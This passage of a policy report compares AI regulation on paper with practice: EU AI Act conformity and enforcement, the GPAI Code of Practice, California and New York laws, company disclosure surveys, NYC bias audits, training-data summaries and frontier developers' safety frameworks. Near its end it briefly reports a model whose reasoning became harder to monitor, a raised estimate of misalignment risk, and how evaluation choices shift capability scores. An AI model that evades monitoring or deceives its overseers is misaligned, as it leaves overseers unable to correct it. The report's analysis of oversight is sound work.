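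### How far a file can stray from a product

Convincing compliance documents can be written for an AI system that doesn't exist. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, invent high-risk AI systems and write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for them. Each excerpt was meant to show that a system met one article of the AI Act, such as Article 9 or 15, though the researchers had the model build faults into two-thirds of the excerpts.

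The excerpts described systems that did not exist. Three people with legal training, some of them students, read each excerpt. Their median plausibility rating was 4 out of 5, meaning that a large European company might well give its assessors something similar. They also rated how likely each system was to comply, and gave the top score in 111 of 360 ratings.

Marino and colleagues tested whether language models could assess compliance, not whether files can be deceptive. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median human rating on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. Short excerpts are also easier to fake than a complete file, and a real regulator can ask to see the product. But if one model can write a file and another can assess it, a firm could complete the whole assessment without anyone running the product.

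### Who checks a high-risk system

Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, vendors of hiring, education, credit-scoring and most other stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance through "internal control", with no outside body involved. The vendor checks its quality management and documentation, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. The European Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses.

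Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the vendor has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the procedure that already governs the product, which often includes an outside assessor.

An outside assessor isn't always independent. Article 43 generally lets the provider of a biometric system choose any notified body, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. Where the AI Office is the supervisor, the summer's amendment now has the Commission entrust the assessment to a notified body, but the provider still pays that body directly, unlike the factories under Gujarat's reform.

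The AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, with exceptions such as systems for critical infrastructure and courts. If a large AI developer sold a CV-sorting tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise a small vendor's tool built on the same model. The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order access to the system. A company that refuses faces penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

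The AI Office can use these powers to inspect products after they are sold, but nothing obliges it to use them on any particular product. In the inspection model, the fine and the chance of a check on conduct made a costly safeguard worthwhile. The Act sets the maximum fine, but the chance of a check depends on budgets and priorities.

### General-purpose models and Commitment 8

Providers of ordinary general-purpose models can meet most of their duties on paper. *Article 53* (European Commission) requires them to describe how they trained and tested a model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It requires a record of the tests but doesn't specify which tests to run. Open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation requirement unless they carry systemic risk.

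Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. They must also report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and mitigate systemic risks, so a provider that discovered a serious risk and only wrote it down would be breaking the law.

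The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns this into detailed commitments. Developers that sign its safety chapter must set out in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within those levels. This is one of the strictest duties in the table because it can stop a release, but it has the same weakness as the hiring tool's threshold, since the developer proposes the levels.

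Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company is responsible for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy "risk culture".

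These requirements address a problem that Waldman, and Krieger and colleagues, found in other fields, where companies appointed well-meaning officers who lacked the power to change anything. Suppose a developer names a head of risk assurance, who asks for 2 per cent of the company's computing power to repeat the safety tests on a new model. If the company refuses, its organisation chart still satisfies the first part of Commitment 8, but the company may breach the second. An inspector could find this out from budgets and computing records.

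Culture is harder to inspect, and a company can easily produce evidence of it with staff surveys and speeches. The Commission's study deals mostly with the allocation of responsibilities, on the grounds that this part most needs clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it. This is also the part of Commitment 8 that a developer could most easily meet on paper.

### From documents to the model itself

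The AI Office can go beyond a developer's documents in stages. Under *Article 91* (European Commission), the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Misleading answers can lead to a fine. So far, the Commission has gone no further than asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents.

The next stage is to test the model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information from the first stage is insufficient. That condition doesn't apply when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Outside experts can run the evaluation for the Office.

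Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, a sensible precaution after the Volkswagen case. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

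Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

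In urgent cases, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. These rules entered into force only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Act also has a gap in its coverage of models before release. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development, so the exemption's scope is debatable. But a developer whose unreleased model causes harm during a test could argue that the Act didn't yet apply.

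### A documentation regime, or a duty to test?

Critics who think the rules produce mainly paperwork can quote plenty of passages from them. In *The EU's AI Act pushes transparency but could overwhelm developers with paperwork*, published on the AI news site *The Decoder*, the lawyer Joerg Heidrich (2025) calls the Code of Practice a case study in overregulation. Heidrich cites the long form for documenting each model and a safety chapter of about 40 pages, and expects development to slow as staff turn to compliance.

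But Heidrich also objects that the Code asks for independent outside evaluators and technical safeguards against reproducing copyrighted works, both of which are demands on conduct. If a company could meet the Code with documents alone, it would have little reason to worry that outside testing might delay its launches.

Supporters of enforcement treat the duties as real but worry that nobody can tell who is meeting them. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in Uuk's newsletter, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

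Defenders of the Act can cite its text against the charge that it only produces paperwork. Article 9 requires tests and changes to the design, Article 15 requires the product to perform, and Article 55 requires developers to reduce the risks they find. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models, and thought it might also shape expectations in other countries.

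The defenders are right that the Act's central safety duties can't lawfully be met on paper. In practice, a firm can still meet them on paper as long as nobody outside it repeats the tests, because the firm chooses the test, sets the threshold and reports the result. A vague word such as "appropriate" makes this easier, since even a regulator who repeated a test would have to show that the firm's threshold was unreasonable.

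If the extend-or-split model is right, the duties in Article 55 are more likely to protect people outside Europe than the override button in a hiring tool is, at least where those duties lead a developer to change a model's training.

### State laws and the June withdrawal

American states have relied more on making developers publish information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law requires no outside audit, but developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, gives developers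 72 hours to report an incident.

California's law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, not only publish them. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can avoid penalties by promising less. The penalties are also low, at up to $1 million per violation in California and rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a developer with a hypothetical turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. If the developer had a 1 per cent chance of being caught, it could justify spending up to €15 million on a safeguard to avoid that fine, but only $10,000 to avoid a single $1 million penalty.

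One framework can serve both California and the EU. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, but also drew on California's SB 53. The draft has headings for the three parts of Commitment 8. As the extend-or-split model predicts, a developer would save little by writing a separate document for each place.

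The US federal government took a very different approach in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models were withdrawn on 12 June and returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework for early government access to top models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

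By June 2026, no fine or order under the AI Act had taken a leading model off the market, and the Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on such models had not yet begun. Measured by effect on products, Washington therefore had the strictest regime that month, though the EU's rules were far more detailed. The withdrawal changed a company's conduct immediately, with little documentation.

The withdrawal may not have made anyone safer. For 19 days nobody could misuse the two models through Anthropic's public service, but customers also lost any protection the models gave them, such as help finding security flaws in their own software. Whether the models were safer when they came back depends on what Anthropic changed in between, which the dates alone don't show.

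An order of this kind also gives other firms nothing to adopt. The June order concerned two particular models and set no general standard for later ones, so a company can't apply it in Brazil the way it can apply Article 9, which describes a process that works anywhere. A firm that promises to follow the strictest rules worldwide is promising to follow written rules, but the June order, the government action that changed products fastest in 2026, did not come from a written rule.

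## Surveys of what companies that cite the AI Act report doing

Companies that follow the AI Act, or want to appear to, often mention it in their annual reports and policies. For *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), the UN agency UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charity of the news and information company Thomson Reuters, collected such statements from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers favoured large companies and sectors where AI could do most harm to workers, and investors could nominate other companies.

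A language model read each company's reports, policies and web pages and filled in a questionnaire, recording an answer only where the text gave one explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The data therefore cover documents and self-reported procedures, but not observed conduct or outcomes.

### About 96 firms outside the EU

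The published percentages lead to a small number of companies.

| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| In the dataset | 2,972 |
| Say they follow a formal AI governance framework (13%) | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act as that framework (53% of those) | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU (47% of those) | 96 |

The 47 per cent figure comes from Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), while the joint report says only that the share is nearly half. The 96 companies are about 3 per cent of the dataset. Because the percentages are rounded, the true number could be between about 91 and 102.

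The published figures disagree in two places. Euronews counts 2,973 companies, one more than the joint report, which doesn't affect the result. The joint report also gives the share of companies that follow a framework as 28.7 per cent in one place, but as 13 per cent in its text and summary. Its sector figures support 13 per cent. The rates it gives for five sectors, from 34.4 per cent in communication services down to 2.9 per cent in energy, imply that about 266 companies in those sectors follow a framework. For the overall share to reach 28.7 per cent, the other six sectors would have to average nearly 39 per cent, but the report puts most of them below 15 per cent.

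Euronews claims that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But being based outside the EU doesn't by itself exempt a company, because the Act also binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, as the article later explains. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that more of the non-EU companies are from the United States than from any other country. Many American technology companies sell in Europe, where fines for the most serious breaches can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, so we would expect this if they were simply obeying the law there.

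So at most 96 of these foreign companies cite the Act without having to follow it. If three-quarters of the 96 sold AI in the EU (an invented figure), only 24 would remain, or 0.8 per cent of the dataset.

Counting companies by where they are headquartered is also a poor way to measure the Brussels effect. A French vendor that gives its Brazilian customers the same safeguards as its French ones is an example of the effect, but it wouldn't be among the 96. An American vendor that follows the Act only in Europe would be counted, even though it hasn't extended the safeguards to customers elsewhere. A sentence in an annual report about alignment with the Act rarely shows which customers get the safeguards.

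Citing the Act doesn't yet commit a company to much, because the high-risk duties still don't apply. The data come from 2025, the project's pilot year. The count could be too low, because it misses suppliers that meet the Act's requirements for a European customer without announcing it.

Among companies that follow a framework, far fewer cite the voluntary ones from the American standards institute NIST (12 per cent) or the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (10 per cent) than cite the AI Act. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest that companies treat the Act as a "gold standard" and are more likely to follow a framework if it is legally binding. That may be so, but companies also have to obey a law, which is a simpler reason to mention it.

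### Strategies are common and specific safeguards are rare

The next table shows how many of all the companies in the dataset publicly report each kind of AI governance.

| What the company reports | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| A policy to limit harm to workers | 14% |
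| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Assessments of AI's effects on human rights | 7% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

These shares describe the whole dataset, but they also limit how many of the 205 companies that cite the Act can be reporting each practice. Only about 80 companies in the dataset report a register of their AI models. Even if all of them cite the Act, at least about 125 of the 205 report no register. By the same reasoning, at least two-thirds of the 205 report no way for employees to complain about AI.

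The 12.4 per cent is the share of companies with a written policy on human oversight, not the share where people review individual decisions. The employer in the hiring example would count if it published its instruction to recruiters, even if they approved every rejection without reading the applications. The figures on workers also describe policies rather than practice. Three-quarters of the companies with a policy to protect workers listed several kinds of safeguard, often without explaining how the safeguards work or how anyone checks them.

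Companies may also have safeguards that they don't mention. The dataset groups companies that say nothing about human oversight with those that say they have no policy. Board oversight is easy to announce and investors like to hear about it, while few people outside a company ask about its model register. Part of the difference between the top and bottom of the table may therefore reflect what companies choose to publish. Fowler (2026), the Foundation's director of responsible business, writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72 per cent of companies conduct no AI impact assessments, but the report found only that 72 per cent don't report any.

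Independent testing is especially rare in these disclosures. About 9 per cent of companies report controls against bias, and 2 per cent of those, or about five companies in the whole dataset, name an outside audit as the control. Judging by the Gujarat experiment, independent checks are among the measures most likely to change what firms do.

### Careful companies may be the ones that cite the Act

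If companies that cite the Act reported more safeguards than the rest, the reason might only be that careful companies are more likely to cite it. Studies of environmental certificates have the same problem. A hiring-software vendor that has tested for bias since 2019 can add a sentence about the AI Act to its website in an afternoon, while a careless competitor may avoid mentioning the law in case a customer asks for details.

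Companies that make one of these disclosures often make the other. Of the 836 companies that report some kind of impact assessment, 28.7 per cent also report a human-oversight policy, compared with only about 6 per cent of the remaining companies, calculated from the overall figure of 12.4 per cent. Assessments may lead companies to adopt oversight policies, but a company with a large compliance department is also likely to have both, and to write about both.

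Company size is one source of these differences. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 16.4 per cent report independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6 per cent of those worth less than $2 billion. The largest companies are also the most likely to sell in Europe and therefore to cite the Act.

Repeated surveys would strengthen the case that the Act has an effect if they showed that companies that first cite it in 2027 then add safeguards faster than similar companies that never cite it. The evidence would still be limited to published statements unless somebody also tested the products.

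### New York's missing bias audits

A company that says nothing about a voluntary practice breaks no rule, so a missing document should be more revealing when the law requires companies to publish it. New York City's Local Law 144, enforceable since July 2023, offers a way to test this with hiring tools. Employers that use certain automated tools must have an independent auditor check them every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

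For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers then asked employers to correct any errors. According to Consumer Reports' summary of the study, *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city at the time. Together, those 267 had published 14 audits and 12 notices.

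Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an audit rate of 5 per cent does not necessarily mean mass disobedience. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same CV-sorting software and only one would need an audit, because the other tells its recruiters that the score is one factor among several.

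The compliance rate therefore depends on how many employers use a tool in a way the law covers, and outsiders don't know that number. The 14 audits would mean 70 per cent compliance if 20 of the 267 employers did so, but only 7 per cent if 200 did. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no document and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

The audits that employers published may give too favourable a picture. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The law doesn't require any particular ratio, but an employer whose tool scores 0.7 has a good reason to keep the audit private, because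 publishing it could invite a discrimination lawsuit. If the employer is caught withholding it, the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

Company disclosures can also omit audits that exist. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about five companies in the Foundation's dataset name an outside audit as a bias control. Some of the audited employers may not be in the dataset, and others may not have described the audit as a control, but the gap is a reason to treat the dataset's lowest figures as minimums. Still, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

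State auditors later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article by DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state concluded enforcement was "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The agency has accepted most of the state's recommendations.

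The gap between 17 and 1 resembles the one between Gujarat's audit reports and the back-checks, though the city's agency had no client to please. One likely reason for the gap is that the agency relied on complaints and had no legal power to demand an employer's internal records. Applicants can hardly complain about a missing audit if they don't know that the employer used a tool, let alone how much weight it gave the score.

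Some employers published no audit because they avoided automated tools altogether. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led them to do this even though the city wasn't enforcing it. Avoiding the tools is a larger change than commissioning an audit, but it leaves no audit for researchers to find. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since nobody has to publish figures on the bias of human recruiters.

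### Training-data summaries under the AI Act

The AI Act's rule on training data offers a similar test. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the data used to train each model, using a template from the Commission. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it.

For most of that year the leading developers published nothing that met the requirement. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had no such summary. Some developers had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. The researchers assessed five summaries, mostly from open-source projects, and four passed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, received top marks throughout. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for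 a large developer, although one that trains on scraped or disputed data has more to lose by describing it.

By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

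The timing fits the inspection model, in which firms produce a document once they can lose money for not having it. Developers may also have been working on the summaries for months and aimed to publish them when enforcement began. Either way, the legal duty alone did not get the leading developers to publish on time.

The low grades reflect missing details. Most providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version they used, so nobody can look up which pages went into the model. The template calls for a list of the web domains a provider's own software collected data from, but AIAL found no provider that listed them. Some providers omit the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block those crawlers. Microsoft's summary describes steps that it "may" use to filter illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether Microsoft took them.

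The lab concludes that most providers are treating the summary as a formality. That is plausible, but the researchers who gave the grades also designed the grading system and campaign for more disclosure. Developers also have commercial reasons to be vague, and the law gives some weight to trade secrets. Even a perfect summary would show only what data a developer used. It would improve conduct only if having to publish it led the developer to choose different data, or if it helped someone else to object.

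The summaries are on public websites, so readers in Brazil or India can use them as easily as readers in France. This part of the Act reaches readers worldwide at no extra cost to the developer, as the theory of voluntary extension would predict for a document.

### Breach or loophole

The lab thinks another 20 models should have had a summary by August. As in New York, some of these omissions may be lawful. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, one summary might cover both, unless the changes were large enough to make Sol a new model. The lab intends to treat such models as separate because both are among the most capable, but this is its own interpretation of the Act.

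The table compares the explanations for a missing document under the two laws.

| Explanation | New York bias audit | AI Act training-data summary | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty doesn't apply | The employer uses no such tool | The provider doesn't offer the model in the EU | No |
| The firm relies on a narrow reading | It says the score is only one factor among several | It says another model's summary covers this one | Depends on the facts |
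| The deadline is later | No equivalent | The model was on the market before August 2025 | No, until August 2027 |
| The document is hard to find | The audit is on an obscure page | The summary is on a general help page | Possibly |
| The firm is withholding it | It had an audit done and kept the result private | It has written a summary but not published it | Yes |

The lab's count of 20 excludes models with the 2027 deadline. It found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, though DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models. Those companies may be ignoring the Act, or some of their models may not legally count as being on the EU market, which is harder to judge when anyone can download a model's weights.

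A loophole can matter more than a breach because a regulator can't fix it by inspecting more often. New York City would have to change the law's definition if most employers fall outside it, but would need investigators if employers are covered and hiding their audits. Counting websites can't show which is true, but internal records could, for example by showing how recruiters used the score. The AI Office has an advantage over New York's agency because it can require a provider to explain why a model has no summary.

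## Frontier developers' safety documents compared with their practice

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks, and system cards, which report the tests and safeguards for a particular model. Outsiders can compare these documents with the companies' visible decisions, such as releasing a model, shelving it or keeping it from an outside tester. They can rarely do this for a vendor of hiring software. The comparison doesn't measure harm, and much of it relies on the companies' own accounts.

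### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters of the voluntary Code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

| Position on the Code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and 15 others |
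| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and other Chinese developers |

The count of 21 signatories overstates how far companies have agreed on safety, because the safety chapter matters only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. It has no practical effect on many of the signatories.

According to Euronews (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, and it must show compliance in some other way. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that decline to sign don't get the legal certainty that signatories do.

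xAI's choice is surprising if developers prefer duties they can meet on paper. It accepted the chapter that can stop a release and declined the two that mostly require disclosure and a copyright policy. One possible reason is that a developer sets its own risk limits under the safety chapter, while describing its training data could help copyright holders sue it.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to sign. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it announced its intention to sign and a plan to expand in Europe, and noted that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers. Europe's importance as a market meets Bradford's condition of market size, but it explains only why OpenAI complies there.

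### One framework for California and the EU

OpenAI published its new *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on models (OpenAI, 2026). As the extend-or-split model predicts, the document is both the framework that California's law requires and the public summary of the one that the EU's Code requires.

OpenAI's framework combines the demands of California and the EU. It uses California's measure of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and covers harmful manipulation, a risk named in the EU's Code. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for each of cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control over a model. Before a release, OpenAI runs tests whose scores suggest whether the model has reached a new tier, then weighs other evidence, such as experts'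 attempts to misuse the model. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't release the model without more safeguards. But the company decides what level is acceptable, and it describes the finding that a model has reached a tier as partly a "holistic judgment".

Some of the promises apply only in Europe.

| Promise | Where OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| Test covered models before release | California and the EU |
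| Investigate safety incidents and report them where the law requires | California and the EU |
| Reassess the framework every 12 months | California and the EU |
| Consider every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models | Models subject to the EU's AI Act |
| Write and carry out a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework | The EU's Code |

The limits on the last two don't fit the simplest version of the extend-or-split model, because updating a report for one more place costs little. The reason for the limits may be the same as for website privacy policies, since each extra promise OpenAI makes in California creates a legal risk there.

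Users outside Europe probably lose little from this difference. If OpenAI re-examines a model for the EU and adds a safeguard, it may well add that safeguard everywhere. The six-monthly promise also has wide exceptions. OpenAI needn't update a report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that released two models in September 2026 and planned another for October might often qualify for an exception.

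OpenAI also divides responsibility along legal borders. An American company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for complying with California's law, while the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for the EU. The framework doesn't specify whether the Irish board could delay a launch that managers in San Francisco wanted. An inspector checking Commitment 8 of the Code, on responsibility for risk, would want to know this. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates the framework needs, an arrangement that Waldman would recognise from privacy compliance.

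OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary policy separate from the one they wrote for regulators. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic tests its models under both that policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. Having two documents could be a sign of decoupling, with one written for regulators and the other guiding the work. It could also be harmless if the voluntary policy is stricter, as OpenAI suggests when it writes that some of its practices go beyond the law.

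One way to tell which safety documents affect a company's practice is to check which one it cites when it makes an expensive decision. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its development of new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: a security incident in July and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework, which is a voluntary policy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The separate framework OpenAI wrote for regulators mainly covers models already released to the public and might not have applied to a training run.

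### Which countries get which version

The extend-or-split model predicts that developers will avoid training a second model for Europe, and Anthropic's releases show that they may have little need for one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is generally available, with filters that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted customers can use it directly.

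Anthropic varies its filters by how much it trusts a customer, not by location, but the same technique would work for countries. This kind of late adjustment could let developers comply only in Europe without training a second model. They would still have reasons to keep such filters everywhere, since a biological weapon made with a model's help in one country could kill people in another.

In 2026 access to a model differed sharply between countries because of the US government. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, it restricted the model to a set of American organisations and wrote that it was coordinating with the government to give others access. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, also cites a Bloomberg report that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July,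 Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, had already described the Trump administration as dictating which companies could use new models.

When a European company waits months for a new model, the cause may therefore be the US government rather than the AI Act. Anyone measuring how much the Act delays European launches has to separate the two causes. Europe is also not always last to get the most sensitive models. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes a programme, begun in May 2026, to give European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure its most advanced models for cybersecurity.

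### What a grade for a safety document measures

Researchers usually have to grade developers on what the developers publish, as the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin did with training-data summaries. A developer can therefore earn a better grade without changing its conduct.

A more candid safety document can also report a higher risk. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and still released the model the card described. A grader who rewards openness should credit Anthropic for disclosing this, even though its estimate of the risk had gone up.

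Even a full account of a test can hide a choice that affects the result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, takes an example from the system card for OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so when its staff test whether a model could carry out such a request, a refusal doesn't show whether the model was unable or only unwilling. OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes, as if the model had carried out the request.

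Suppose a model gets 100 dangerous tasks. It completes 30, fails at 20 and refuses 50 (the figures are invented).

| How the tester treats refusals | Share of tasks the model can do |
|---|---|
| As successes | 80% |
| Leaves them out | 60% |
| As failures | 30% |

If the developer's limit is 50 per cent, the model crosses it under the first two methods and stays below it under the third. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one. But another developer could choose the third method, report it honestly and get a lower score for an equally dangerous model. Martino Lena objects that the Code leaves such decisions to developers and doesn't make them disclose each one as a decision. The proposed remedy is for the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that it can compare them across companies.

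To show that the Code changed practice, a researcher would also need to know what developers did before it. In July 2025, the month before the Act's duties for model providers began, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's safety measures to existing industry practices. In its July 2026 statement, OpenAI wrote that the Code builds on work the company had already done, and that it had for years tested models before release, published system cards with major releases and brought in outside experts.

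If that is accurate, much of OpenAI's compliance is paper compliance by a company that was already fairly careful. OpenAI has reason to say this, since it wants credit for good intentions and wants rules to stay flexible. In the same statement, OpenAI says it had strengthened its approach in line with the EU's rules, so it does claim some change. Its clearest example of a product change is the extension of its labels and watermarks for AI-generated content from images to audio, which falls under a separate EU code on transparency.

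### Commitments that developers rewrote

Developers can change their own safety frameworks. Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports critics' complaint that OpenAI quietly dropped manipulation from the risks its Preparedness Framework covers, a change it made in April 2025. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators does cover manipulation, which is some evidence that the EU's Code made OpenAI address a risk it would otherwise have left out.

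But the new text on manipulation commits OpenAI to very little. OpenAI sets no tiers for it, calls its own approach "exploratory" and suggests that watching for influence campaigns after release works better than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI may be right, because a single persuasive answer looks harmless and a campaign appears only across thousands of accounts. Still, without tiers, the framework sets no level of manipulation at which staff must hold a model back.

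Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records new thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold can make a policy stricter or looser, and some changes only correct a definition that didn't fit the technology. But a threshold that a developer can move after seeing what its next model can do protects the public less than a fixed one. OpenAI has promised to publish a log of material changes to its regulatory framework within 30 days, with its reasons. The log would help outsiders notice if the framework was weakened, but it wouldn't let them prevent it.

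A developer can also accept a weaker safeguard without changing its framework. According to Martino Lena's description of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before answering, had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard and stating that it would accept no further loss of monitoring. The disclosure let the public learn of the loss but didn't make the notes easier to monitor.

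### When a model recognises a test

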